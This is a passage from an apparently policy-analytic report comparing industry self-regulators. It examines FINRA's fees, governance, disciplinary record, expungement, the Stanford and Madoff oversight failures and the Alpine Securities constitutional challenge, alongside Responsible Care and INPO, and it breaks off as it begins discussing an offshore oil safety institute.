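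The industry has a better defence, which is that the programme covers more than pollution. The pollution studies measure emissions of toxic chemicals, the subject of one of the six original codes. Members may have become better at planning for emergencies, transporting chemicals or advising customers, and the emissions data would not show it. King and Lenox acknowledge this possibility.

Michael Givel, who studied previously confidential documents from the association, argued that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The codes set no targets and the association was reluctant to punish anyone, which fits this view. But a company that joins to protect its reputation may still prevent accidents, because accidents damage its reputation. Givel's argument about motives is therefore compatible with the safety benefit that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found.

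The association approved new codes on product safety and process safety in 2012 and still requires certification. None of the plant-level studies uses data from after 2010, so they cannot show whether the new codes have made plants safer. Researchers could repeat the comparisons with newer emissions and accident records, but they would need the association to tell them which companies were members and when.

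## Who pays for FINRA, and who controls it?

Large brokerages pay about two-thirds of FINRA's fees but elect only 3 of its 22 governors. Small firms pay about an eighth and also elect 3. No brokerage can stop paying without leaving the business. Any influence large firms get for their fees must therefore come mainly from something other than votes or the threat to leave.

### How membership became compulsory

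The Maloney Act of 1938 kept membership in self-regulatory associations voluntary but gave brokers a strong reason to join. An association could require its members to charge outside firms the same prices as the public, without the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm outside the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) therefore struggled to make a profit. The Act had created a selective incentive of the kind Olson described.

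In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more control over self-regulatory organizations. It required them to submit proposed rule changes to the SEC and let the SEC amend their existing rules on its own initiative. Congress also required NASD's board to include at least one person from outside the brokerage industry to represent investors and the companies that issue securities.

Until Congress ended the option in 1983, a broker could stay out of NASD and have the SEC supervise it directly. A brokerage that deals with the public must now belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokerages. Some firms that trade only on exchanges they belong to are exempt, but the SEC has narrowed that exemption, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), which sets out FINRA's case for higher fees.

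A firm that dislikes FINRA can still give up brokerage, for example by becoming an investment adviser, which FINRA does not oversee. FINRA's membership fell from 4,146 firms in 2013 to 3,298 in 2023. Most of the firms that left were small, and about three-quarters of their brokers typically stayed registered through another firm.

The merger that created FINRA in 2007 helped large firms more than small ones. Many large firms had belonged to both NASD and the New York Stock Exchange and had answered to two rulebooks and two sets of examiners, whereas most small firms had dealt only with NASD. Small firms also lost voting power. Each NASD member had one vote in elections for the whole board, which favoured small firms because there were so many of them. Under FINRA's by-laws, firms vote only for the seats reserved for their own size. NASD paid each member $35,000 when the merger went through,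 in anticipation of the expected savings.

### What a small firm and a very large firm pay

The gross income assessment, FINRA's fee on revenue, has seven bands. As with income tax, each band's rate applies only to the revenue inside that band. The table applies the 2026 rates in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* to two invented firms.

| Band of annual revenue | 2026 rate | Firm with $5 million | Firm with $30 billion |
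|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | $1,200 flat | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $1 million to $25 million | 0.1827% | $7,308 | $43,848 |
| $25 million to $50 million | 0.3909% | – | $97,725 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 0.0779% | – | $38,950 |
| $100 million to $5 billion | 0.0549% | – | $2,690,100 |
| $5 billion to $25 billion | 0.0597% | – | $11,940,000 |
| Above $25 billion | 0.1286% | – | $6,430,000 |
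| **Total** | | **$8,508** | **$21,241,823** |
| Share of the firm's revenue | | 0.17% | 0.07% |

The large firm has 6,000 times the revenue of the small one but pays about 2,500 times as much. Firms in between can pay a higher rate than either. A firm with revenue of $50 million would owe $142,773, or 0.29 per cent.

The trading activity fee is mostly a charge on sales. In 2026 it is $0.000195 for each share sold, up to $9.79 per trade, so selling 1,000 shares costs about 20 cents. The personnel assessment is $245 for each of a firm's first five brokers and falls in steps to $225 for each one after the twenty-fifth. A firm with ten brokers pays $2,400.

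Brokerages often pass these fees on to their customers and brokers. FINRA looked at about 25 firms that mainly serve individual investors and found that most charged the trading fee to their customers. Many firms also make their brokers pay the personnel assessment and the cost of qualifying exams. Customers are unlikely to notice the trading fee, which in 2023 averaged about 31 cents on a $100,000 sale of shares. Firms therefore have less reason to resist an increase in this fee than in the income assessment, which is harder to pass on.

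FINRA charges for particular services, including $395 for the main stockbroker exam and $300 for a standard review of an advertisement. It expects such charges to bring in $420 million in 2026.

Fines are a smaller source of money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the fines imposed that year at $74.2 million. A regulator that depends on fines might look for violations to fund itself, so FINRA budgets as if it will collect none and does not base staff pay on them. The board can spend fines only on certain purposes, such as technology, investor education and replenishing reserves. Some of this spending would otherwise have to come from fees or reserves, so fines still relieve members of some costs.

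### Higher fees, then rebates

In March 2024 FINRA's board unanimously approved a plan to raise fees, and FINRA filed it with the SEC that November. FINRA argued that new SEC rules, heavier trading, wages and technology were making its costs grow faster than its revenue. By 2029 the new rates should bring in about $450 million a year more than the old ones.

Between 2024 and 2029 the trading fee on shares, which is the fee firms most often pass to customers, will rise fastest, by 50 per cent. The personnel assessment will rise by 40 to 45 per cent and most income assessment rates by about 32 per cent. FINRA says it set different increases because record industry revenue had already increased what the income assessment brought in, and it wanted its three main fees to raise roughly comparable amounts.

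FINRA took in more money in 2025 than it had expected. FINRA's *2025 Annual Budget Summary* (2025) forecast operating revenue of $1,461 million and operating expenses of $1,375 million. FINRA also planned to spend $140 million on projects such as new technology, so it expected to draw $54 million from its reserves. Because markets were busy, it instead took in $1,616 million, even after rebates. Together with its subsidiaries, FINRA made $252.8 million in 2025, mostly from investing its reserves.

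FINRA's board returned $50 million of 2024 fees to members in 2025 and $100 million of 2025 fees in March 2026. According to FINRA's *Member Firm Fee Rebate* (2026), each eligible firm got back its $1,200 minimum fee, and the firms shared the rest in proportion to their other regulatory fees. The $1,200 payments to about 3,200 firms would total less than $4 million of the $100 million, so most of the rebate probably went to large firms.

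FINRA is cutting its spending as well. For 2026 it has budgeted $1,224 million for operating expenses, about 11 per cent less than the year before, against operating revenue of $1,623 million. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) allocates $140 million of the difference to projects, $94 million to one-off costs and the remaining $165 million to reserves. The budgeted workforce falls from 4,382 to 3,812.

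A critic could say that FINRA is giving money back to the firms it oversees while cutting its own staff. FINRA says it is becoming more efficient and that a not-for-profit body should aim to break even. The budget figures don't show whether FINRA's oversight is getting worse, but they do show that its financial forecasts were too pessimistic when it asked for higher fees.

FINRA's reserves originally came from the sale of Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD had created, and the board wants them to cover at least a year's spending. The reserves make FINRA less dependent on its members in any one year. They have also saved members money by letting FINRA put off raising fees, since it used more than $600 million of them to cover operating losses between 2010 and 2019, according to FINRA (2020).

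### Who sits on the board

Members elect seven of the ten industry governors. Large firms choose three, mid-size firms one and small firms three, and each firm has one vote within its group. The board appoints the other three to represent particular kinds of business, such as mutual fund companies. It also appoints the 11 public governors, from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Members therefore can't vote the public governors out, but neither the SEC nor the public chooses them.

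| | Large firms (over 500 brokers) | Mid-size firms (151 to 500) | Small firms (up to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 141 | 212 | 2,952 |
| Governors they elect | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of FINRA's fee revenue | 67% | 16–17% | 12% |
| Share of FINRA's examination time | 32% | About 11% | 57% |
| FINRA's fees as a share of firms' revenue | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.23–0.26% |

FINRA's board approves its budget, fees and rebates. Most FINRA rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect, but fee changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. Some SEC staff work only on overseeing FINRA and a similar body for municipal bonds. In 2019 the SEC carried out more than 160 examinations of FINRA, some of which rechecked FINRA's own examinations of brokerages. Every three years the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC oversees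 FINRA.

### Do large firms get influence for their money?

The best evidence that member firms can influence their regulator comes from the 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, NASD, owned the Nasdaq market and regulated the dealers who set prices on it. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had coordinated their prices at investors' expense and that NASD had failed to enforce its rules against them. It also found that these dealers had too much influence over NASD. NASD settled without admitting the findings, agreeing to spend an additional $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

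FINRA no longer owns Nasdaq, and no single firm has much financial power over FINRA. The $30 billion firm's income assessment would be only 1.3 per cent of FINRA's expected operating revenue for 2026, and the firm can't refuse to pay. By comparison, the average INPO member provides more than 4 per cent of INPO's budget.

Governors elected by large firms take part in FINRA's financial decisions. In March 2026 the chair of the board, Scott Curtis, and the chair of its finance committee, John Vaccaro, both held seats that large firms vote to fill. A large-firm governor also led the finance committee in 2024, though the board's chair was then a public governor. A chair has only one vote but can help decide what the board discusses.

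The industry influenced FINRA's 2024 fee plan without blocking it. FINRA (2024) says it changed the plan several times after hearing from industry governors and members' advisory committees. Members wanted early notice, an increase spread over several years, and each kind of firm to keep paying about the same share. FINRA put off more than 90 per cent of the increase until 2026 or later. All the governors, including those from the industry, then voted for it.

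Large firms would probably gain more from influencing rules than from influencing fees. Members told FINRA that its fees are a much smaller burden than the rules they have to follow. Total fees have averaged about 0.3 per cent of members' revenue since 2013, so even a large discount would save a firm little compared with avoiding an expensive rule.

#### Whether large firms pay their share

FINRA says large firms subsidise small ones. Large firms provide 67 per cent of its fee revenue but take up 32 per cent of its examination time, while small firms provide 12 per cent and take up 57 per cent. However, FINRA also monitors trading across the markets, and the firms that trade most presumably account for some of that cost. These figures therefore probably overstate the subsidy.

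FINRA also argues that large firms should pay more because they gain more from well-regulated markets. By that standard, they may be paying too little. If a firm's benefit rises in line with its revenue, every firm should pay the same percentage of revenue, but large firms paid 0.18 per cent and mid-size firms 0.26 per cent. Large firms' lower rate could reflect their influence, or just the lower cost of overseeing one big firm than many small ones. Mid-size firms have the strongest complaint about the formula, since their fees will rise to 0.36 per cent of revenue by 2029 if their revenue stays the same.

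#### Small firms' complaints

Small firms complain that FINRA's rules suit large companies with compliance departments. FINRA accepts that oversight costs small firms relatively more, and says this is why its fee structure favours them. However, lower fees do not reduce the cost of following the rules. FINRA has left the $1,200 minimum fee unchanged. By 2029 annual fees will rise by about $625 for the median firm with ten or fewer brokers and by about $415,000 for the median large firm.

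One change to the fee formula hurt some small firms. In 2009 FINRA proposed charging each firm on its latest annual revenue or its three-year average, whichever gave the higher fee, so that FINRA's income would fall less sharply in bad years. The proposal also raised the personnel assessment. The SEC received 745 comment letters about it and approved it (SEC, 2009).

Under this formula, a firm with revenue of $6 million for two years and $3 million in the third would pay as if its revenue were $5 million. At 2026 rates, it would owe $8,508 instead of $4,854. Small firms waited five years for an exemption, which FINRA granted in 2014 to firms with revenue of $25 million or less, saying the formula had unintended effects on smaller members.

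#### Penalties for large and small firms

Small firms also say that FINRA punishes them more harshly than large ones. A fair test would compare the penalties for similar violations by firms of different sizes. Counting fines isn't enough, because large firms have more customers and can do more harm.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis compared the SEC's own cases against large and smaller brokerages. He found that large firms and their employees were less likely to be banned from the industry for similar violations and similar harm to investors. The SEC was also more likely to take action against a large firm without charging any individual.

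His results are about the SEC, so they do not show that FINRA treats large firms leniently, but they suggest that leniency can have causes other than membership fees. Large firms can afford better lawyers, for example, and it may be harder to tell which of their employees was responsible. If FINRA's penalties showed the same pattern, that alone would not prove that large firms had bought better treatment. FINRA says it sets fines according to the facts of each case and its published guidelines, without regard to revenue.

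#### The public governors' ties to finance

The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, doubts that the public governors represent the public. It has complained that many of them have had careers in finance or sit on the boards of financial companies, and that few have worked to protect small investors.

FINRA's rules deal with only part of this complaint, because a former financial executive can still qualify as a public governor. Former executives understand the industry and may spot problems an outsider would miss, but they may also share its assumptions about which rules are reasonable. FINRA could reserve some public seats for people who have represented investors, which would answer PIABA's complaint without excluding everyone who knows finance.

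### Is "self-regulation" the wrong name?

Other critics, including Peirce and the Heritage Foundation, think the industry has too little control over FINRA for it to be called self-regulatory. Firms have to join, they elect only a third of the board, and the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules.

A dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trades in American shares and options, supports this view. The SEC ordered 26 self-regulatory organizations to build it, and FINRA has one vote among them. FINRA opposed the funding plan because of its cost to FINRA and its members. The SEC approved the plan anyway, which obliged FINRA to help carry it out.

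The SEC can also give FINRA more work without paying for it. When the SEC adopts new rules for brokerages, FINRA often has to check that firms follow them, and its members cover the cost. FINRA presents this as a benefit because its work costs taxpayers nothing, but to a critic it looks like a privately funded federal programme.

FINRA replies that its members still play a large part. They sit on its board and advisory committees and comment on proposed rules, and people from member firms help decide some disciplinary cases. This gives the industry much more say than it would have over an ordinary federal agency, but far less control than the utilities have over INPO.

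## How well has FINRA policed its members?

FINRA publishes the disciplinary history of every broker it registers. Researchers have used these records to show that many brokers stay in the business after misconduct and that many of them offend again. FINRA and its predecessor, NASD, also examined Allen Stanford's and Bernard Madoff's firms for years without uncovering their frauds. No one knows how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it, which leaves few firms for comparison.

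### Brokers with misconduct on their record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used records from BrokerCheck, a free public website, to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. The study covered about 1.2 million people, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent. About a third of the advisers with misconduct were repeat offenders. An earlier version of the paper (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

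Misconduct here means six of the 23 kinds of BrokerCheck entry listed in *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021): customer complaints that ended in a settlement, customer complaints that ended in an award, final decisions by regulators, criminal cases, civil cases, and departures from a job after allegations. Some people with these entries did nothing wrong, since a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid the cost of fighting it. But the definition leaves out many trivial complaints. For example, a spoken complaint counts only if the firm settled it for more than $15,000 (or $10,000 before 2009).

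About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those find another job in the industry within a year, which partly undoes the punishment. Including those who keep their jobs, roughly 72 per cent of offenders are still in the industry a year later.

Misconduct varies widely among firms. It is concentrated at those that serve ordinary investors, and in counties with high incomes, elderly populations and low levels of education. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms "specialize" in misconduct and look for customers who won't check a broker's history, while others use a clean record to attract customers who will. If so, an honest brokerage loses little when a dishonest one cheats somebody, and may even gain customers, whereas an accident at one chemical company or nuclear utility hurts its competitors.

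FINRA deserves some credit for these findings, because they depend on records it makes firms file and then publishes. Nobody could do a similar study of INPO's plant evaluations, which are confidential. But FINRA's records also show that it knew who the repeat offenders were and let many of them stay registered. It could have acted sooner against people with several settled complaints, even if it could not reasonably have barred everyone with one.

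The study doesn't show that FINRA favours the large firms where misconduct was most common. A firm with many ordinary customers will attract more complaints however strictly FINRA treats it. Some of the misconduct may also have occurred in investment advisory work, which FINRA does not oversee and which about half of all brokers are also registered to do.

### Deleting the record

Much of what BrokerCheck displays is unverified. A customer's written complaint can appear there unchecked and may name the wrong broker. FINRA therefore lets brokers ask an arbitrator, a private judge from a pool FINRA maintains, to delete an allegation. This process is called expungement.

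An arbitrator may approve a deletion only if the allegation was false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved. The SEC approved this standard on the understanding that deletion would be an extraordinary remedy, according to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022).

Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 expungement requests filed between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 per cent of the allegations that customers and firms made in that period. Arbitrators granted 84 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits. An earlier version of their paper, *Deleting misconduct*, gives a 70 per cent success rate for all attempts, including those that ended without a ruling.

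Brokers who had allegations deleted from their records by arbitrators were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had deleted only false allegations, these brokers should have behaved about as well as others in similar jobs. Their jobs may explain part of the gap with the average broker. Honigsberg and Jacob classed 72 per cent of the brokers who asked for deletions as retail brokers, who deal with ordinary customers, compared with 36 per cent of other brokers.

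To find out whether deletion itself changed brokers' behaviour, the researchers used the random element in how arbitrators are chosen. FINRA's computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and the two sides then strike out names and rank the rest. Some lists contain more lenient arbitrators than others. A broker's honesty does not affect the draw, so if brokers with lenient lists behave worse afterwards, the deletions are probably the cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the same instrumental variable method to study Responsible Care, but with a less convincing instrument.

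Among brokers whose result depended on the draw, those who won deletion of an allegation later had about 0.31 more years with an allegation against them than those who lost. More than half of that difference seems to have come from allegations that the brokers also got deleted, which makes it harder to interpret. Brokers who win once may take more risks with customers' money, or they may have learned how to win again.

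There are good reasons to expect brokers to behave worse after an allegation is deleted from their records. FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, and a deleted allegation doesn't count as a previous offence. By one of Honigsberg and Jacob's estimates, winning a deletion also made brokers 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm, which gave them more time to reoffend.

The deletion process, which FINRA runs, also hurts FINRA's own work. It removes allegations from the regulators' database as well as the public website, and regulators use brokers' histories to decide which firms to inspect.

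More brokers would probably have sought expungement if they had known about it or found it cheaper. Honigsberg and Jacob telephoned 554 brokers, of whom 19 agreed to talk. Many of the 19 had never heard of expungement. Most of those who had heard of it put the cost at $25,000 to $50,000, not including any settlement. The sample is too small to represent all brokers, but at that price successful brokers can most easily afford expungement.

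Pressure for reform grew after 2016. PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, counted 545 deletions in 2018, up from 59 in 2015, according to Welsch's *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records. Why That's a Problem* (2021). These counts presumably cover only some kinds of cases, because Honigsberg and Jacob's data imply an average of about 450 successful deletions a year between 2007 and 2016.

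FINRA proposed a special roster of arbitrators for these deletion requests but withdrew the proposal in May 2021. Investment Advisor (2022) reported that FINRA was also considering taking the decisions away from arbitrators. In 2023, with the SEC's approval, FINRA kept arbitration but tightened the rules. A broker who files a separate request now goes before three specially qualified arbitrators, drawn at random, who must all agree. Brokers have to meet deadlines, and state regulators receive notice and can take part in the hearing. Unanimity should make deletions rarer, but the published research covers requests made under the old rules and doesn't measure the effect of the change.

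### Stanford and Madoff

Stanford and Madoff both ran Ponzi schemes, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Stanford's brokerage in Houston sold certificates of deposit (CDs) from a bank he owned in Antigua. Madoff ran a brokerage in New York and invented the returns of his separate investment business.

In FINRA (2009), four of FINRA's public governors, with help from outside lawyers, reviewed the examinations of both men's firms. They were frank about FINRA's mistakes, but the lawyers interviewed only current FINRA employees, so former staff and the SEC did not get to give their side.

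NASD received credible warnings about the Stanford CDs from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. In September 2003 an anonymous insider wrote that Stanford's business was a "massive Ponzi scheme" and explained how it worked. An NASD analyst sent the letter to the SEC and closed the matter, because he had been taught in training that CDs were not securities and so were outside NASD's authority. The Dallas office, which examined Stanford's firm, did not see the letter until May 2009.

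In 2005, an examiner in Dallas became suspicious of Stanford's bank, which claimed high, steady returns from ordinary investments in developed markets. The examiner later said that if the returns were real, the bank's managers were "smarter than Goldman Sachs". That July, the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the Dallas office a five-page letter calling the bank's CDs a possible fraud. The examiner mistakenly thought the letter meant the SEC had taken over the case, and stopped pursuing it.

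A colleague in Dallas opened a separate investigation in response to the letter. An enforcement lawyer in the office repeatedly told her that the CDs were not securities, and nobody did a full legal analysis. The investigation ended with a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. NASD's successor, FINRA, did not start investigating the CDs as a fraud until January 2008. Customers of Stanford's brokerage held about $1.5 billion of the CDs in October 2004. When the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion in it.

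NASD's staff had more authority than they thought. NASD could punish a member for dishonourable business conduct even if it involved no securities. It could also have brought a fraud case if the firm's customers were selling shares to buy the CDs. Some were, but the examiners didn't check for this by comparing customers' sales with their purchases.

The SEC had known for longer and done less about it. Its examiners in Fort Worth concluded in 1997 that Stanford was probably running a Ponzi scheme, and reached much the same conclusion in 1998, 2002 and 2004, according to *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns Regarding Robert Allen Stanford's Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2010), a report by the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Each time, the examiners tried to persuade the SEC's enforcement lawyers to act, but the lawyers made no meaningful effort until late 2005.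 Senior officials in Fort Worth believed headquarters judged them on how many cases they brought, so they discouraged slow and complicated ones.

The inspector general also found that the SEC's enforcement lawyers had passed the Stanford case to NASD in 2005 "apparently as a precursor to closing the matter". The head of NASD's Dallas office was shocked. NASD, unlike the SEC, could not compel people outside the industry to produce evidence, so she did not see how it could succeed where the SEC had struggled. She did not voice this objection.

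NASD bears much less of the blame for Madoff. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* says that FINRA or NASD examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, and its trading every year from 1997. But Madoff kept the investment business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts and left it out of his filings. The review committee found no sign that anyone had warned FINRA about it. Even after the SEC made Madoff register as an investment adviser in 2006, FINRA had no authority over the investment business.

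FINRA's examiners missed some clues. They saw large, regular payments from Madoff to a related firm that brought him investors, and commissions from a London affiliate that now appears to have laundered money for the scheme. Following up on either might have led them to the fraud. The examiners relied almost entirely on what firms told them, and the committee recommended checking members' figures against outside sources such as banks and auditors.

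The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures* (2009). Its inspector general found that the complaints gave the agency "more than ample information", as quoted in beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The SEC also had authority over investment advisers, which FINRA lacked. The SEC was therefore mainly responsible for the failure over Madoff, but it shared responsibility with FINRA for the failure over Stanford.

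Neither case looks much like a regulator going easy on a firm because of the fees it paid. The review committee blamed poor training, confusion about legal authority, scattered records and too much reliance on routine examinations, which it considered poorly suited to finding complicated frauds. The head of NASD's Dallas office until 2003 later became Stanford's head of compliance, but the committee found no sign that this affected the examinations. The SEC's former head of enforcement in Fort Worth, who had helped quash investigations of Stanford, also did legal work for him briefly in 2006.

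The committee wanted FINRA to have a specialist fraud unit, a single database of warnings about each firm, and authority over investment advisers. FINRA's management was already planning the fraud unit. Authority over advisers would have needed an act of Congress, and FINRA still does not have it.

### Fewer penalties than before

FINRA punishes fewer firms and people than it and its predecessors did 20 years ago. The table compares the 2009 review's yearly averages for 2004 to 2008 with FINRA's figures for 2025.

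| | Average, 2004–08 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 1 |
| Individuals barred | 433 | 187 |
| Fines | $97.4 million | $74.2 million |
| Member firms | 4,895 (end of 2008) | About 3,200 |
| Registered individuals | 664,975 (end of 2008) | About 630,000 |

The industry's shrinkage explains only a small part of the fall in penalties. FINRA barred about 3 in 10,000 registered people in 2025, compared with 6 or 7 in the earlier period. Expulsions fell from about 1 in 250 firms to fewer than 1 in 3,000. Fines fell by roughly half after inflation, though this comparison is slightly rough because the earlier figure is for fines collected and the later one is for fines imposed.

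A critic would say the fall in penalties shows that FINRA has become a weaker regulator, and FINRA could answer that many of the worst firms have closed. Some brokers have also moved into investment advice, where FINRA can't discipline them. A single year's figures can be unusual too, especially for expulsions, which are rare. Repeating Egan and colleagues' study with recent data could settle the argument. If complaints had fallen as fast as penalties, FINRA would have a good defence.

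### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

Expulsion is FINRA's harshest penalty and has also become its most vulnerable one in court. FINRA accused the brokerage Alpine Securities of stealing from its customers, partly through unreasonable fees, and sought to expel it in a fast-track proceeding. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA had no constitutional right to do so.

Alpine relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars a private body from using government power unless a government agency keeps ultimate control. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the agency must be able to approve, reject or change what the private body does. FINRA's power raises this issue because brokers can't avoid it by declining to join.

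Alpine argued that FINRA was unlawful whether it was private or part of the government. If it was part of the government, Alpine said, its hearing officers were improperly appointed. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who hold significant federal power, but FINRA appoints its own hearing officers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave Alpine a small victory in November 2024 by barring FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA could otherwise put an expulsion into effect before the SEC had reviewed it. An expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later SEC decision can't bring the business back, as a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The court thought Alpine would probably win its argument that the SEC therefore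 lacked final control over this one penalty.

The court let the rest of the disciplinary case continue. It did not decide the argument about appointments, because Alpine had not shown that appearing before FINRA's hearing officers would cause it irreparable harm. The ruling was preliminary, so the judges estimated Alpine's chances of winning and did not finally decide whether FINRA's powers were lawful.

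Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, and so has no say in most cases until somebody appeals. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* points out that earlier in the same case Walker had described FINRA's activities as under government control "from start to finish". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, although Alpine could use either.

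Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take up the broader questions. The Justice Department opposed the request, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), and the Court denied it without comment in June 2025. FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* reports that FINRA has since proposed changing its rules on fast-track expulsions and similar penalties to match the ruling.

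The case then returned to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims, holding that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC oversight, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell said only an appeals court could hear the remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, so the constitutional question is still open.

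### How much the SEC controls

The SEC's control over self-regulation has grown in steps. The 1938 act let it review NASD's penalties, and Congress added control over the rules in 1975. A D.C. Circuit decision now makes it likely that the SEC must have a chance to review an expulsion before the firm has to close. The private nondelegation doctrine requires some of this control, because Congress could not force every brokerage to obey a private body that answered to nobody in government.

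People who accept this as necessary for effective policing can point out that compulsory membership stops firms from free riding, and that compulsion is lawful only if the SEC supervises the body. Van Koten's experiments also suggest that an industry body enforces more when somebody checks its work. Critics such as Peirce and the Heritage Foundation reply that little self-regulation remains. The law review article *Between Contract and Command* defends a middle position. It stresses that FINRA's authority rests partly on a contract with its members, which critics often overlook when they treat FINRA like a public agency. But a brokerage has to sign the contract or leave the business, which weakens this argument.

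Both sides may overestimate what formal control achieves. The SEC approved the strict standard for deleting misconduct records, and arbitrators then granted five out of six requests. The SEC could have overruled NASD's view that Stanford's CDs were not securities, but it sent NASD a letter and left the work to NASD. The SEC has the most power over the wording of FINRA's rules, while FINRA still largely controls daily enforcement, as Walker complained.

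A higher court could extend the ruling on expulsions to other penalties. The SEC might then have to review contested fines and suspensions before they took effect, which would require many more staff. Congress turned to self-regulation in 1938 largely to avoid that expense.

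## Which conditions separate strong industry bodies from weak ones?

A strong industry body gets its members to do things they would otherwise put off or avoid. The table lists six conditions that might explain why some bodies do this better than others. Evidence from offshore oil, Japan and American factories gives the most support to the last condition, a government backstop, and some support to another, how much a firm loses by leaving. Firms have a reason to set up a body when one firm's failure hurts all the others, but this shared risk has not been enough to make the body strong.

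| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts all | Yes | For accidents, less for routine emissions | Weakly |
| Members do not compete on what the body oversees | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Results can be measured | Routine safety, but not the risk of a meltdown | Yes, from public emissions data | Complaints, but not hidden fraud |
| The body can impose a real penalty | Yes, with help from the insurer and the NRC | Expulsion, apparently never used | Fines, bars and expulsion |
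| Leaving is costly | Yes, because of insurance | Not very | Yes, the firm must close its brokerage |
| Government backstop | The NRC inspects the same plants | Mostly the threat of new laws | The SEC supervises FINRA |

### What three cases can show

Nuclear utilities share the harm from one another's accidents more fully than chemical companies or brokerages do. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that the nuclear industry "knows we sink or swim together". Although his company ran dozens of power plants, he said he always knew what was going on at its two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Chemical companies shared the harm from one another's accidents after Bhopal, while a brokerage may gain customers when a rival cheats its clients.

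Utilities also lose little by helping one another with safety. A company that teaches another how to maintain a valve doesn't lose customers. Competition need not end this cooperation, since the companies that bought reactors to sell power at market prices still belonged to INPO. By contrast, chemical companies compete partly on cost, which pollution controls raise, and brokers compete partly on honesty.

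Measurement alone does not separate the three bodies. Chemical plants' emissions were public, yet Responsible Care's codes set no targets for them. But INPO judges its members by what it measures. Around 2011, about 40 per cent of nuclear sites had its top grade and 10 to 15 per cent had a lower grade of 3 or 4, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the other chief executives on the spot.

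FINRA has the strongest formal penalties, while INPO depends on other organisations to give its criticism consequences. The utilities' mutual insurer, NEIL, requires its members to belong to INPO or show how they will arrange equivalent oversight. When the commission reported, no utility had taken the second option. A chemical company, by contrast, could resign from its trade association and keep running its plants.

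Three cases can't show which of these differences matter. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and three bodies show at most three of those combinations. Responsible Care had no penalty it was willing to use, no serious consequences for members that left and no agency supervising it, so any one of these gaps could explain its weakness. The ranking of the bodies is also uncertain, because the evidence on how much each achieved is incomplete.

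A body can also create some of the conditions that make it strong. INPO invented its own grades, and its members chose to let their insurer read its reports. INPO may also have helped unify the industry. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Rees's book on INPO, which the commission quotes. Someone comparing industry bodies decades later could therefore mistake something INPO achieved for a cause of its success.

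### An INPO for offshore oil

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 people and spilled 5 million barrels of oil, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The commission that President Barack Obama appointed to investigate called for stronger government regulation and also urged the oil industry to set up a safety institute modelled on INPO.

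The commission thought the oil industry had the money and the motive. One company's blowout had hurt the whole industry, as Three Mile Island had hurt all nuclear utilities. The government also had unusually strong leverage because it manages offshore oil on the public's behalf, so it could refuse to let a company drill unless the company joined the institute.

But the commission also saw reasons why INPO's methods might not transfer:

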